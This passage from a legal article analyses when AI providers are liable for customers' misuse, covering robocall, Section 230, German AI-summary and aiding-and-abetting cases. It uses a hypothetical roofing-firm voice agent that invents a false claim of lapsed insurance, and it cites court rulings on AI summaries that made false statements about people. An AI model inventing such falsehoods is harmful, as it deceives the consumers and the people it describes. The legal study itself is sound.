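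The League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters did raise the question when they sued Kramer, Voice Broadcasting, Life and Lingo under the TCPA, the Voting Rights Act and two state election laws. Voice Broadcasting and Life asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that they hadn't initiated the calls and that Kramer alone was responsible for the content.

In March 2025 Judge Steven McAuliffe, in New Hampshire, let the TCPA claim against Voice Broadcasting and Life proceed. He assumed, without deciding, that neither company had physically placed the calls, but said they might still be liable depending on what they knew and how involved they were. He pointed to allegations that Voice Broadcasting had suggested the extra sentence and used technology to conceal its clients' identities, and that Life had supplied the calling services. The complaint also quoted Voice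 Broadcasting's advertising, which offered free phone lists and a search of "hundreds of millions of records" for likely prospects, but the judge didn't single out that offer when he explained his decision.

The extra sentence strongly implied that Voice Broadcasting knew what the recording said. It also defeated the argument that the calls were exempt as political calls, because even exempt calls need a working way to opt out, and Sullivan's private phone number was not one. Voice Broadcasting may have suggested the sentence to comply with the law, but it became some of the best evidence against the company. This creates an awkward incentive, because a vendor that had never listened to the recording would have looked less involved.

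The settlement, by contrast, requires Voice Broadcasting and Life to check their clients' calls. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025), approved that May, they agreed to collect a signed statement for every number a client displays. An employee must listen to each recording before the calls go out. If the employee finds false numbers or intimidating messages, the companies must drop the client and alert the authorities. The companies acknowledged that Kramer's call had the potential to intimidate voters, but they did not admit to being the callers. The plaintiffs had already agreed to drop their claims against Lingo in March.

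Kramer never responded to the amended complaint, so he lost by default, meaning the court treated the plaintiffs' factual allegations as conceded. In *Report and Recommendation* (2025), Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc proposed a permanent ban on similar campaigns and $7,500 for each of the three voters. The award combined $500 under the TCPA and $2,000 under the state laws, all tripled because Kramer had acted knowingly. In *Order* (2025), McAuliffe approved the award and the ban in November. Kramer had earlier been acquitted of criminal charges over the same calls.

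The default ruling held Kramer liable for the acts of Voice Broadcasting and Life, which had placed the calls as his agents. The more important question for AI providers is whether those companies were also liable for their customer's campaign, but the dispute over that ended in a settlement.

The League of Women Voters' *First Amended Complaint* (2024) also did not name as defendants the two parties closest to an AI provider's usual position, Carpenter and the company that made the software he used. Leaving them out makes sense under the involvement test, because Carpenter produced the false voice but didn't place the calls or arrange their distribution, and the software company was even less directly involved. It may also have been a tactical choice, and no court decided that either of them was free of responsibility.

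### Courts no longer have to follow the FCC

The March 2025 ruling relied heavily on the FCC's interpretation of the TCPA. Three months later, in McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson (2025), the Supreme Court held that the FCC's interpretation doesn't bind trial courts. Many judges had believed it did, because the Hobbs Act sends challenges to FCC orders straight to the appeals courts. The Wisconsin judge, for instance, had treated the FCC's 2015 ruling as binding. A trial judge in a private lawsuit must now decide independently what the TCPA means, while giving the FCC's view appropriate respect.

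The Act doesn't contain the words "so involved", so a judge could decide that only the person who physically places a call initiates it. That would suit defendants who, like O'Rielly, think the law should be enforced against the businesses behind the calls. But Montes might lose even on this narrow reading, because a man who loads the numbers and presses start can naturally be said to have made the calls.

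The knowledge factor looks more vulnerable. In ordinary English, knowing that someone else is making a call is different from making it. A judge who reads the Act afresh might therefore reject a claim like the one against Smartbiz but allow one like Cunningham's. Plaintiffs would then have to rely on other law, such as the federal rule against knowingly giving substantial assistance to unlawful telemarketers.

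The FCC's declaration about AI voices also no longer binds courts in private lawsuits. That probably matters less, because the Act itself covers "artificial" voices, and a synthetic voice easily fits that term.

### What would make an AI provider the caller

TextMe wrote its whole message and was not the caller, although help with the script counted against Dialing Services, Montes and Voice Broadcasting. The TextMe ruling matters for voice models because they compose nearly every word a homeowner hears. If control of the words were enough, the provider would be the caller in almost every deployment, however little it knew about the customer.

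On the FCC's approach, the provider in the running example probably would not count as the caller, because the roofing firm bought the list, decided when to call and started the campaign. A provider can therefore fail to qualify as a conduit because its model writes the message, yet still not be the caller. The comparison with TextMe isn't perfect, since TextMe sent an invitation to an app, whereas the agent improvises a sales pitch and may get the facts wrong. But those mistakes fit a claim about a defective product better than one about who dialled.

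The answer could change if the provider sent an engineer to the firm, and the engineer rewrote the agent's opening line because it put people off. The FCC accused Dialing Services of doing roughly this, and a judge who still follows the FCC would count it as involvement in the message. Rewriting one line while the firm controls everything else might not be enough by itself to make the provider the caller, but it would make it hard for the provider to claim that it didn't know what the calls were for.

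The call list is probably the riskiest part of a campaign for a provider to work on. These calls are unlawful because the recipients never agreed to them, and whoever picks the recipients is well placed to check for consent. If the provider's engineer sorts the firm's purchased numbers by roof age and tells the agent to start with the oldest, the provider has helped decide who gets called and in what order. A standard sorting tool that the firm runs itself is closer to TextMe, because the firm still makes those decisions.

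An engineer can also become involved in timing unintentionally. It would be natural to test the agent on a hundred real homeowners before a full launch. If the engineer loads those numbers and presses start, that is very close to what Montes did, and the homeowners receive the same calls even if the engineer considers them a test. Without the homeowners' consent, those calls alone could cost $50,000 in statutory damages, or $150,000 if tripled.

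The displayed number is easier to handle, because a provider can limit customers to numbers they have shown to be theirs. Offering a local number that belongs to the roofing firm is not spoofing. A provider would be in a much weaker position if it let customers enter any number and left the feature unchanged after complaints.

Precautions can count as involvement too, as Voice Broadcasting found. The risk seems smaller when a provider builds the same precaution into every customer's system. YouMail added an opt-out link to its users' replies, and the FCC thought this too small a part of the message to make YouMail the caller. An AI provider could make every voice agent say whom it is calling for and offer to stop calling, without anyone reading a particular customer's prompt. An engineer who adds such a line to the roofing firm's prompt by hand will probably read the rest of it. If the engineer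 also learns that the firm bought its list and that nobody on it agreed to the calls, the provider can either stop the campaign or keep helping with calls it knows are unlawful.

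## Contributing to unlawful content

The homeowners' TCPA claim doesn't depend on what the agent said. Someone who paid for repairs after the agent told them their insurance had lapsed may also want to sue over the lie itself, and a provider could try to invoke Section 230 against that claim. The judge in Montes thought Section 230 immunity probably didn't cover a claim about the intrusion of a phone call, but a claim about what the caller said is closer to the kind Congress wanted to block.

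Section 230 forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. Congress feared that services would restrict what people could post if they were liable for every message, because nobody can check millions of posts in advance. The protection is broader than what the EU gives hosts, since an American service normally keeps it even after someone reports an unlawful post. Section 230 doesn't cover federal crimes or most intellectual property claims.

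A defendant must meet three conditions, which appear in the Second Circuit's *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025):

1. It provides or uses an interactive computer service, such as a website or an app.
2. The claim rests on information from another "information content provider".
3. The claim would make the defendant answer for that information as if it had published or spoken it.

AI providers have the most trouble showing that the information came from someone else. Under the Act, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a content provider, so a service and its user can both be responsible for the same advertisement. If both are, the service has no immunity for that advertisement but keeps its immunity for the rest of its site.

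### What counts as a material contribution

Courts read "in part" to require a material contribution. The service must have helped to create what makes the content unlawful, and supplying a tool that works the same for lawful and unlawful content isn't enough. A literal reading would remove most of the protection, because a website that offers its users a text box and a spelling checker has in some sense helped to develop their posts.

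The leading case concerned Roommates.com, a site for people who wanted to share a home. Subscribers had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether their children would live with them, and to give their preferences about housemates on the same points. The site used the answers to decide which listings each person saw. Fair-housing groups sued, alleging unlawful discrimination. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, refused the site immunity for the questions and the filtering. The site had written the questions and the possible answers, and nobody could register without choosing one. The court said that developing content means "materially contributing to its alleged unlawfulness", in a passage quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *9th Circuit Affirms Immunity* (2008). Adding to the content in a general way is not enough. The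 site kept its immunity for an open comment box in which some users asked for housemates of a particular race or religion, because it had only invited them to describe themselves and what they wanted.

A company can also contribute by paying other people to produce the content. Accusearch ran a website that sold private telephone records, and it argued that the outside researchers it hired to obtain them had provided the information. The Tenth Circuit rejected this argument in 2009, holding that a service is responsible for content if it specifically encourages the development of what makes that content offensive. Accusearch had done so by taking orders for confidential records and paying people to get them.

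LeadClick managed a network of affiliates, independent marketers who earn a commission for sending shoppers to a merchant's site. Some affiliates advertised a client's weight-loss products on pages that imitated news reports. LeadClick didn't write those pages, but it recruited and paid affiliates who used them, and it bought advertising space on real news sites to resell to affiliates. Its employees also advised affiliates to make a weight-loss claim more realistic by lowering the number of pounds lost. In 2016 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, refused LeadClick immunity and upheld a judgment against it for its own part in the deception.

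The same court went further in EZ Lynk. The company sells a device that plugs into a car and lets the owner reprogram the car's computer. Outside developers write the programs, called tunes, and owners download them from EZ Lynk's cloud service. Many are "delete tunes", which can disable the car's emissions controls. The US government sued under the Clean Air Act, which bans the sale of devices for defeating those controls. EZ Lynk answered that it made only a device and an app and created no content, according to Sidley's *Second Circuit Clarifies Scope of Communications Decency Act Immunity* (2025). The trial judge agreed and dismissed the case under Section 230.

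The Second Circuit revived it in August 2025, because the government had alleged a good deal of cooperation with the developers:

- EZ Lynk worked with PPEI, a maker of delete tunes, on early tests about two years before the 2016 launch, and previewed an updated device for it before a 2018 launch.
- It also collaborated with another maker, GDP Tuning, before the system went on sale.
- PPEI's owner helped to run EZ Lynk's Facebook group, where hundreds of posts discussed deleting emissions controls. EZ Lynk's staff "liked" some of them.
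- According to some posts, EZ Lynk's support staff helped drivers who were having trouble installing the system for this purpose.

The judges thought these facts, if true, would support an inference that EZ Lynk had courted the makers of delete tunes and worked with them to make sure the tunes ran on its system. The law professor Eric Goldman objects in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* that every app store gives developers technical specifications and reviews their products. He is right that help with compatibility is too common to prove much. The support staff's alleged help with the unlawful use seems stronger evidence, but it is unclear from the ruling how much of this the government needed to allege.

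AI providers also give selected developers early access and help them test their products. This is normally harmless. The risk would be much greater if a developer sold roofing firms a ready-made script to frighten homeowners about their insurance, and the provider's staff helped the firms get it working.

### Two rulings on the same day

On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court for northern California decided two cases about nearly the same fraud. Scammers placed advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that falsely showed well-known investors and financial advisers offering stock tips. People who responded ended up in WhatsApp groups, where the scammers urged them to buy shares in a small Chinese company. Once the price rose, the scammers sold their own shares. The plaintiffs in both cases sued Meta, which owns all three services.

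| | Bouck v. Meta | Suddeth v. Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Who sued | Investors who lost money | Financial professionals whose identities the scammers used |
| What Meta allegedly did | Generated text and images for the advertisements | Reviewed finished advertisements and showed them to likely targets |
| Did Section 230 protect Meta? | No, on the facts alleged | Yes, against most of the claims |
| Outcome that day | Claims for assisting fraud, negligence and unjust enrichment went ahead | The judge dismissed the complaint but allowed a new one |

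The Bouck plaintiffs' argument relied on three Meta advertising tools. One selects the format and images likely to perform best, and another recombines the advertiser's own pictures and text. The third, Advantage+ Creative, uses generative AI to alter images and write new text. When a Reuters journalist tested it by requesting an advertisement about earning 10% a week, the tool repeated the offer and added lines about no longer living paycheck to paycheck and earning steady income from a "proven system". Seeborg reasoned that Meta had created such language, even though the scammers may have inspired it. Law professor Rebecca Tushnet quotes the decision at length in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*.

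The Reuters example is less clear than the judge made it sound. Asking people whether they are tired of living from paycheck to paycheck is ordinary persuasion, but calling the system "proven" adds a factual claim, which is false if the advertiser is a fraud. The test also shows only what the tool can write. At trial, the plaintiffs would have had to prove that the tool wrote something false in the advertisements that deceived them. At this stage, they needed only to allege that the scammers had used Meta's tools on some of those advertisements.

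Seeborg built on Forrest v. Meta (2024), in which scammers impersonated a prominent businessman to promote a cryptocurrency fraud. That court refused to dismiss the claims because Meta's tools could affect what the advertisements looked like, and so might have contributed to their illegality. Bouck was a stronger case because Meta's software had allegedly written part of the message.

In *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Northern District of California, 2026), the complaint blamed only the scammers for creating the advertisements, but the plaintiffs argued that Meta had developed the content by amplifying it. Judge Seeborg called this argument "nothing more than an averment of facilitation". He followed earlier rulings about a forum whose features had helped users to buy drugs and a dating app that had connected a boy with adult men. Meta's targeting tools were content-neutral, and the scammers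 had chosen how to use them.

The two results came from different complaints and don't prove that Meta behaved differently. The Suddeth plaintiffs may not have known whether the scammers had used the generative tools. Seeborg gave them 21 days to file a new complaint.

The court in Bouck also considered what Meta knew, because the investors accused it of knowingly assisting the fraud. One advertisement showed a senior Bank of America strategist offering free stock tips on WhatsApp. Judge Seeborg thought the advertised daily returns were absurd and said that even a quick look would have raised suspicion. Meta answered that only software had reviewed the advertisement. Seeborg found this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use software for the review and could not then plead ignorance. He thought a jury could infer that Meta had actual knowledge of the fraud.

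Tushnet points out that this part of the ruling penalises Meta for having an automated review when it could have had none. In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Goldman complains that Seeborg didn't properly examine when a machine's processing counts as a company's knowledge. Seeborg did limit his reasoning to advertisements that were ridiculous on their face, and accepted that a routine review often won't show knowledge. A provider whose software scans customers' prompts could face the same argument if a prompt contained an obvious fraud.

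### After the immunity is gone

On 11 June 2026, less than three months after the Bouck plaintiffs' success, Seeborg dismissed their case under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998. The Act bars most class actions that use state law to sue over false statements in connection with trading in nationally listed shares. The plaintiffs had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to make the false statements. But the Act barred their claim if those statements led them to buy the shares, and the claim failed anyway if the statements made no difference to their decision. On 17 July another judge of the same court followed this reasoning in two more cases about penny-stock advertisements, Daigneau and Irving.

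These rulings didn't reverse the March decision on Section 230. They also wouldn't help a provider against the homeowners, whose losses have nothing to do with shares. The homeowners would still have to prove a legal wrong, such as negligence. Roommates.com, for example, lost its immunity in 2008 but won the case in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit decided that the Fair Housing Act doesn't apply to people choosing a housemate.

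A company that loses its immunity may have a First Amendment defence. Crowell & Moring suggest that material a platform adds should count as the platform's own expression and so be protected, although they note that a California ruling of August 2026 calls this into question. The defence would be little help with a lie told to sell roof repairs, because the First Amendment doesn't protect false commercial speech.

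Even a temporary loss of immunity can be expensive. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Meta tried to appeal immediately against rulings that denied it immunity. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for a Ninth Circuit panel, dismissed the appeals. A company that loses a Section 230 argument in that circuit will therefore usually have to go through the exchange of evidence, and perhaps a trial, before it can appeal.

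### Three edits to a sales script

Material contribution is easier to judge when the changes are small. For example, the roofing manager might draft an opening line and ask the model to improve it.

If the model only corrects the grammar, the provider has contributed nothing unlawful. Under the Roommates.com opinion, a site that corrects spelling or trims a user's text keeps its immunity as long as the edit has nothing to do with the illegality. It would lose that immunity if it deleted the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a work of art. So if the manager wrote "you're insurance have lapsed" and the model fixed the sentence, the lie would still be entirely his. Correct grammar does make a fraud more believable, as LeadClick's edits did, but LeadClick's employees changed the factual claim, which a grammar correction leaves intact.

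The model might instead make a true claim more vivid. The manager writes that hail damaged many roofs in the area, and the model turns this into "last week's hail punched holes in roofs all over town". If the new wording is also true, there is no unlawful content for the provider to contribute to. The calls may still be illegal, whatever their wording, because the homeowners never agreed to them.

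Vivid language is riskier when the claim it expresses is false. Judging by Forrest, a company may lose immunity by improving the look of a fraudulent advertisement, but under Suddeth it can show the same advertisement to millions of likely victims and stay protected. Showing the advertisement that widely probably does more harm than improving its look. The distinction comes from the wording of the Act, under which immunity depends on who created or developed the information, not on how many people it reached.

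In the last version, the manager asks only for more bookings and the model invents the lapsed insurance. The provider's claim to immunity is weakest here because everything that makes the statement unlawful came from the model, even though nobody wanted the lie. If the manager had asked for it, the provider would have a better argument that the content was his, at least until the model added details such as a made-up cancellation date. The misaligned deployment is still better for the provider on a charge of assisting fraud, because there may be no fraud to assist.

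### Google's AI summaries in German courts

German courts have already dealt with AI-generated false statements that appeared in none of the model's sources. Two Munich publishers complained about the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. Someone had searched for one publisher's name together with the German word for a scam, which Google's search box suggested. The overview's answer was "yes", and it linked the publishers to unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publishers.

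In a judgment dated 28 May 2026, the regional court LG München I (2026) held that the overviews were Google's own content. The system had summarised the results in its own words and structure and, more importantly for the court, had made statements that none of the linked pages contained. The victims could not sue the owners of those pages over statements the owners had never written, so treating the overview like a list of links would have left a gap in the victims' protection. Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a chance to disprove a statement doesn't normally excuse the person who made it.

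The ruling denied Google the exemption for hosts under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, but its consequences were limited. The court ordered Google to stop making most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and awarded no damages. Such an order doesn't require fault on Google's part. The ruling was also interim, and Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

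Other courts have ruled both ways. On 1 June 2026 a Berlin court rejected trade mark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court thought users understand such texts as summaries of other people's websites, for which the search company supplies only the technical framework. In September a court in Aachen sided with the Munich court. Google's AI Mode had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor, and Google had twice refused to act on his complaints. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, quotes the court as saying that Google could have found the mistake by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI.

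The Munich ruling is harder to apply to a provider whose customer runs the service. The court held Google responsible because Google offered the AI to users and because it alone could influence the algorithms. In the roofing case, the firm offered the agent to the public, while the provider controlled how the model worked. The Munich court had no reason to say which role matters more, since Google had both.

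### Whether every generative tool becomes a co-author

The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter object that a generative tool responds to what its user enters and works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. They argue that if this makes targeting software neutral, it should make a text generator neutral too. Otherwise, every company offering such a tool would become a co-author of whatever its customers make with it and might have to check enormous numbers of outputs, the burden Section 230 was supposed to prevent.

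The comparison overlooks that a text generator can add a false claim to an honest draft, whereas targeting software leaves the advertiser's message unchanged. A tool that added false claims to one script in ten would treat all its customers alike, but the claims would still not have come from the customers.

Co-authoring the words is also different from contributing to what makes them unlawful. The agent in the roofing example composes nearly everything it says, but nobody can sue over its greetings or appointment times. A court would need to trace only the false statements to their sources. This is often easier with an AI system than with human co-authors, if the customer or the provider has kept the prompt and the transcripts.

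The objection does succeed against the broadest versions of the rule. If a company were responsible for a text just because its model produced the wording and structure, as part of the Munich judgment might suggest, almost every output would qualify, including an accurate translation of a customer's lie. Almost every output would also qualify if polishing an advertisement's appearance were enough, as Forrest may imply. The rule is much easier to defend when it covers only false or otherwise unlawful material that the model added.

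Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that a company should answer for mistakes in its AI summaries just as it would if it had paid people to write them. This is a good argument against Google, which publishes its own summaries. But Schneier treats an AI system as the agent of whoever deploys it, so in the roofing example his argument mainly supports holding the firm responsible. An advertising agency is a better comparison for the provider. American regulators have long held agencies liable for a client's false advertisement if the agency helped create it and knew, or should have known, that it was deceptive.

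That requirement of knowledge or carelessness could disappear if courts describe the provider as the creator of a statement. Baran and colleagues stress that someone accused of assisting another's wrong must normally have known about it, whereas some claims against a creator require no knowledge or intent. Their example is false advertising under the Lanham Act, the federal trade mark law. Consumers such as the homeowners can't sue under the Act, which protects commercial interests, but a rival roofer who lost customers because of the lie might be able to. If a court treated the model's invention as the provider's own advertising claim, the rival wouldn't have to show that anyone at the provider had heard of the roofing firm.

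## Helping a customer while knowing of the harm

If the roofing manager told the agent to lie, the homeowners could accuse the provider of knowingly assisting the fraud. Much would depend on what the provider knew, and a company can be aware of misuse in quite different ways:

- The provider knows that some of its customers use voice agents for fraud, but not which ones.
- It knows that this roofing firm is lying to homeowners.
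- It strongly suspects the firm and makes sure not to find out.
- It wants the lie to work, perhaps because it earns a fee for every inspection.

Every large provider presumably knows that some of its customers are dishonest. To know this about a particular customer, it needs a source, such as a complaint, a scan of the customer's traffic or an employee who works there.

Lawyers call the deliberate avoidance of knowledge wilful blindness. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026) sets out the test from Global-Tech v. SEB, a 2011 Supreme Court patent case. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Merely knowing of a serious risk is recklessness, and failing to notice a risk one should have noticed is negligence, so neither meets the test. A provider that never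 reads its customers' prompts therefore isn't wilfully blind to what they contain. But if a dozen homeowners complain to the provider about the roofing firm, and one of the provider's managers tells staff not to open the firm's transcripts, the provider is probably wilfully blind.

### The burglar's bookkeeper

American courts often start from Halberstam v. Welch, a 1983 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington. Bernard Welch, a burglar, killed Michael Halberstam during a break-in. Halberstam's estate also sued Linda Hamilton, who had lived with Welch for five years. Welch had no job, but he went out most evenings, came home with antiques and jewellery, and melted down some of the metal in a furnace in their garage. Hamilton kept the books, had the buyers make their cheques out to her and falsified her tax returns at his direction. She wasn't present at the killing, and the estate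 didn't claim that she knew about it.

The court held her liable for the death anyway. It used three elements, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* quotes:

1. Someone commits a wrongful act that causes an injury.
2. The helper is generally aware, at the time of helping, of playing a part in something unlawful.
3. The helper knowingly and substantially assists the wrong.

To decide whether help was substantial, the court looked at six factors: the nature of the wrong, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, the helper's relationship with the wrongdoer, the helper's state of mind and how long the help lasted. Hamilton was not present at the burglaries, but she gave Welch a way to turn stolen goods into usable money, which every burglar needs. She also knew Welch was committing some kind of property crime, and violence is a foreseeable risk of such crime.

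A helper can therefore be liable for more than the wrong it knew about. If the provider's staff knowingly helped the roofing firm invent hail damage, the homeowners could argue that a second lie, about their insurance, was a foreseeable result.

### Weighing knowledge against help

Congress named Halberstam as the framework for a 2016 law that lets victims of terrorism sue those who knowingly help terrorists. After a gunman attacked the Reina nightclub in Istanbul for ISIS, a victim's family sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under this law. They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to remove the group. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in 2023.

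The justices accepted that the companies knew they were playing some part in what ISIS did, but held that a court must weigh knowledge and help together. The plaintiff needs stronger evidence that the defendant consciously took part in the wrong if the help was slight or remote, and a court can more easily infer this intent if the help was direct and extraordinary.

In Taamneh, the companies gave ISIS the same accounts and automatic recommendations as everyone else, and the Court described their relationship with the group as "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent". The family didn't allege that ISIS had used the platforms to plan the attack, or even that the gunman had used them. They did allege that Google had approved some ISIS videos for a share of advertising revenue, but they didn't say how many videos or how much money, so it could have been one video and $50.

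The Court also found that communications companies have no general duty to cut off customers after discovering that they use the service for unlawful purposes. It left open the possibility of liability in other cases, such as when a company provides a routine service in an unusual way or a platform deliberately promotes one terrorist group's content. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that the common-law principles in the opinion might not apply in other contexts.

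The homeowners could more easily show a close connection between the provider and the harm than the family in Taamneh could, because the provider's model delivered the lie directly to them. But if the provider gave the customer only general access, none of its employees knew about the lie, and a close connection can't make up for a complete lack of knowledge.

### The gunmakers and the pharmacy

In 2021 Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that had reached its drug cartels. It alleged that the companies kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, failed to control how dealers sold their guns, and designed some models to appeal to cartel members. In 2025, after Taamneh, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that the alleged conduct did not amount to aiding and abetting.

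According to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the gun manufacturers sold to wholesalers, not directly to dealers, and Mexico never named the dealers it accused of breaking the law. Its complaint therefore alleged only that the manufacturers knew some unidentified dealers were doing so. The summary describes this as indifference rather than assistance. It adds that it is far from clear whether supplying dealers known to break the law, without doing anything more, could ever amount to aiding and abetting.

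The Court contrasted the gunmakers with the mail-order pharmacy in Direct Sales v. United States (1943). The pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, while a typical physician bought 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The doctor was therefore buying at least 300 times as much morphine by weight. The pharmacy encouraged him with special discounts and high-pressure selling, and continued after law enforcement warned it. The Court had held that a jury could convict the pharmacy of joining his illegal business.

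An AI provider that sells directly to the roofing firm is better placed than the gunmakers to know its buyer. But 3,000 phone calls are much weaker evidence of wrongdoing than 60,000 morphine tablets, because many honest businesses make that many calls. The provider's conduct would be closer to the pharmacy's if it learned that a regulator had warned the firm about its calls and then offered the firm a discount to double them. The 250 notices that Smartbiz allegedly received would matter for the same reason.

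Kagan also wrote that a manufacturer doesn't become the accomplice of every "unaffiliated retailer" it fails to stop from breaking the law (The Volokh Conspiracy, *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). The word "unaffiliated" could become important for AI providers because some of their customers are also business partners, as BBVA is for OpenAI.

### Cox and the limits of knowledge in copyright law

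Cox Communications supplies internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies used a service called MarkMonitor to find people sharing songs illegally. In roughly two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying the connections involved. Cox warned subscribers and suspended some of them. It said these steps had ended 98% of the infringement it identified. But it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The appeals court ordered the damages to be reassessed but agreed that Cox was liable for serving people it knew were infringing.

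All nine justices voted to reverse on 25 March 2026, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, said that a service provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent in just two ways:

- The provider induced the infringement, meaning that it actively encouraged it through specific acts. The file-sharing company Grokster had marketed its software as a tool for copying music.
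- The provider tailored its service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial lawful use. Sony's own Betamax video recorder had passed this test in 1984, because people could lawfully record a programme to watch it later.

Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it is not enough to make a company liable. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed the law without explaining why. She would have applied the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. Her example was someone who gives a gun to a person they are certain will shoot someone with it. The law can treat that as intentional help even if the giver didn't want anyone to get hurt.

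Cox lacked such certainty about any particular person. A notice identified a connection but not the person using it, who could have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some connections belonged to regional internet companies with thousands of users. An AI provider usually has less doubt about who is involved. The roofing firm has one business account, the same prompt governs every call, and the words pass through the provider's machines. If a complaint led the provider to that prompt, it wouldn't need to guess who was responsible.

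Sotomayor also objected that under the majority's rule, a company could safely sell an internet connection to a man who announces that his previous supplier cut him off for piracy. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, accept this but point out that the local power company could serve him too. They think courts could not administer a rule that made suppliers of general-purpose technology answer for its misuse. This argument is a good defence of electricity and internet access, but it works less well for a service that can identify the misuse and stop it without cutting off anything else. Ochoa similarly criticises the majority for ignoring the difference between selling a video recorder and running a service. The seller of a recorder has no further contact with the buyer, whereas someone running a service can learn about a customer's conduct while they can still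 stop helping.

The ruling will probably protect AI companies whose users copy protected works. The Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), expects it to make lawsuits over such copying harder to win. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, thinks attention may turn to direct liability, which the case did not address. That could be a problem for generative AI companies, because a copyright owner can argue that the model made the copy.

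There are good reasons not to apply the same rule to a provider accused of assisting fraud. The Copyright Act does not mention liability for other people's infringement, and Thomas was reluctant to extend the liability that earlier courts had read into it. Fraud and negligence are mainly matters of state law, on which state courts have the last word, and many of those courts have long recognised liability for aiding and abetting. Thomas also modelled his two categories on patent law, which has no particular connection with negligence or fraud.

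Trademark law is closely related to copyright but has a different rule. Under Inwood v. Ives (1982), a manufacturer is liable if it continues to supply someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. Ochoa notes that this is nearly the standard the Court rejected in Cox. He expects trademark defendants to cite Cox against the Inwood rule, and sees no good reason for the two fields to differ. He may be right about trademarks, but a court hearing a fraud claim would more naturally turn to Taamneh, which relies on the general law of wrongs.

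### Two rules based on knowledge

The federal Telemarketing Sales Rule makes some helpers liable without proof that they wanted the violation to succeed. It forbids anyone to give substantial assistance or support to a seller or telemarketer while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, that the seller or telemarketer is breaking the rule's main provisions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that wrote the rule, doesn't count casual or incidental dealings unrelated to the violation, such as cleaning the telemarketer's office. Supplying a list of people to call may count as substantial assistance.

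Under this rule, a provider that has received credible complaints about unlawful calls can't use its decision not to investigate them as a defense. But the rule may not help the homeowners much, because it covers only campaigns with more than one interstate call and largely exempts calls where the customer buys only after a face-to-face sales meeting, as someone might after a roof inspection. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they each lost more than $50,000, so the FTC and state attorneys general are more likely to use the rule.

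The FTC also enforces the general ban on deceptive business practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act. Under its "means and instrumentalities" doctrine, a company breaks that ban by giving others the means to mislead the public. In 2024 the FTC applied this doctrine to Rytr, a small company whose AI writing service could generate customer reviews. Rytr settled, and the final order banned it from offering any service for writing reviews or testimonials. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented.

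Ferguson later became chairman, and the White House told the agency to review old orders that might hold back AI. In December 2025 the agency cancelled the settlement. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains that courts and the agency have recognised at least three situations where the doctrine may apply, and that the complaint against Rytr fitted none of them.

| Situation | Why it didn't fit Rytr | How it might arise with the roofing firm |
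|---|---|---|
| A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material | The complaint alleged only that customers might have used the tool to make such material | The provider's engineer writes the line about lapsed insurance |
| The product or service is inherently deceptive | The tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for the customer to edit | The provider sells an agent whose only function is to announce false lapses |
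| The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use its product to deceive | Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint didn't allege that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that they were using them to deceive | The provider has seen transcripts of the lie and keeps the agent running |

The complaint had a serious gap, as the agency said, because it didn't allege that anyone had published a false review. But a user who generates thousands of reviews is unlikely to have tried thousands of products, and the agency could reasonably have asked whether Rytr had noticed such users. Rytr keeps a record of how much each customer writes, unlike the pencil or typewriter maker to which Ferguson's dissent had compared it.

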